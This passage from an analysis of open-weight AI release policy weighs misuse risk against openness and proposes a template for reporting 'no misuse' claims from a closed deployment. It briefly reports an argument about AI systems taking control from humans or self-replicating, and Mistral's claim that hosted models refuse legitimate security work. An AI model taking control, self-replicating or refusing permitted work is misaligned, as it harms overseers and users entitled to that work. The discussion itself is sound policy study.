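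Meta reports doing something like this. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* judged the remaining risk acceptable for deployment within Meta AI, a hosted service, so the finding does not cover downloadable weights. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026), the company said it had added safety training to the open version and that the model had passed release criteria derived from Meta's own scaling framework. Meta also keeps its newer Muse Wonder model closed. Alexandr Wang, speaking for the company, cited security and performance as reasons for generally not opening its most advanced technology (TechCentral.ie, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

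Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, object that a capability score is an input to a risk estimate and cannot replace it, because the score leaves out who might attack, what they would target and how the harm would happen. They suggest that developers model complete scenarios, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with tolerance levels set in advance.

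In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write that OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with existing models seems sensible, but that the baseline keeps changing. They also question who decides whether a model is safe to release, since OpenAI relied on an internal framework without outside oversight. Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

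The objection from Touzet and colleagues is strongest when tests show that a model gives attackers substantial help, because the developer then needs to know how many people would use that help. A closed deployment is one of the few sources of evidence on this, though a weak one. If thorough tests show that even a modified version gives attackers no useful help, the number of people who try hardly matters.

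### Releasing without a long window

Some people would publish even a model that carries real risk, because they expect openness to prevent greater harm. Greenblatt makes this case most starkly, with an estimate of 100,000 deaths a year. Most of that figure comes from a small added chance, estimated at somewhat more than 0.1% a year, of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed around 30 million people. A chance of exactly 0.1% would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so the estimate depends on the chance being several times higher or some pandemics being much worse.

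Greenblatt weighs these deaths against a roughly 30% chance that AI systems eventually take control from humans. Open weights let outside researchers study and modify capable models, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt thinks the resulting reduction in takeover risk probably outweighs the deaths. The post doesn't recommend campaigning for such releases, and it advises people worried mainly about AI takeover not to campaign against them. The balance would change once models could substantially speed up AI research, replicate on their own or accelerate weapons research.

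The best reply starts from Greenblatt's concession that the benefits of releasing the weights would be substantially lower if companies gave safety researchers better access. Hosted fine-tuning and supervised access to the weights could provide much of the research value without giving every attacker a copy. Greenblatt also says that a release would be a "unilateral and aggressive action" unless an impartial, unconflicted and legitimate third party made the decision.

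Mistral argues that defenders need open weights now because hosted models often refuse legitimate security work, and an organisation that loses access during an attack is in serious trouble. On a test of reproducing a real software flaw and then patching it, Mistral reports that Large 4 scores 82%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score near zero because they refuse. But in its own preview, Mistral gave vetted partners lighter moderation while it still held the weights, so a provider can solve the refusal problem without publishing the weights, though defenders would still depend on the provider.

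Mark Zuckerberg has argued that a small number of companies should not control advanced AI, as CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports. A six-month window only delays wider control, so his argument counts more against keeping weights secret permanently than against waiting. The forum post *Some thoughts on open-source AI* also starts from a strong presumption in favour of openness, but raises the concern that attack will outpace defence. It describes a hostile state with new weapons as a more central danger than terrorists. A closed deployment would reveal little about that danger, since a state can wait for the weights and run them privately.

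In July 2024, a report by the NTIA, a US government agency, recommended monitoring the risks of open weights but not immediately restricting them, according to Longterm Wiki. That is a reasonable default while models are weak, but if a model might be the first to give novices serious help, evidence of harm could arrive after its weights are public.

### What to publish with a claim of no misuse

A developer that says it saw no misuse should give enough detail for others to calculate how strong that evidence is. AI companies rarely do this even for laboratory tests. Kaur looked at nine public documents on leading models and found only one result with exact counts of both harmful cases and trials. It came from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, where four of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt but did not report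 how many of the 1,640 were harmful, so readers can't work out the rate per response.

The form below adapts Kaur's reporting template to a closed deployment, with entries for six months on the invented service.

| Item | Entry for the invented service |
|---|---|
| Model and period | One unchanged version, six months |
| Event counted | Start of a serious attempt at mass harm, as defined before launch |
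| Exposure | 60 million user-months, with the number of distinct users |
| Recognised attempts | None, with one case unresolved |
| Detection sensitivity | 30%, from 30 of 100 planted tests recognised (95% interval 22% to 40%) |
| Follow-up | None after the sixth month; assumed mean delay of eight months |
| Blind spots | Conversations the provider does not store, shared reseller accounts, people who waited for the weights |
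| Resulting bound | 5.6 attempts a month, or 8.9 if the unresolved case was real |
| Decision rule | The two rates compared, the prior odds, the loss ratio and the resulting threshold |
| Other evidence | Tests of the modified model, uplift trials and comparison with public weights |

The developer should also give the bound for longer delays. An outside auditor could check the unresolved case and the planted tests without making users' conversations public.

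Kaur wants developers to state that a clean result cannot show safety from harms too rare for a test to detect, and to name the evidence they rely on instead. For the hypothetical service, this statement would cover attempts to start an epidemic.
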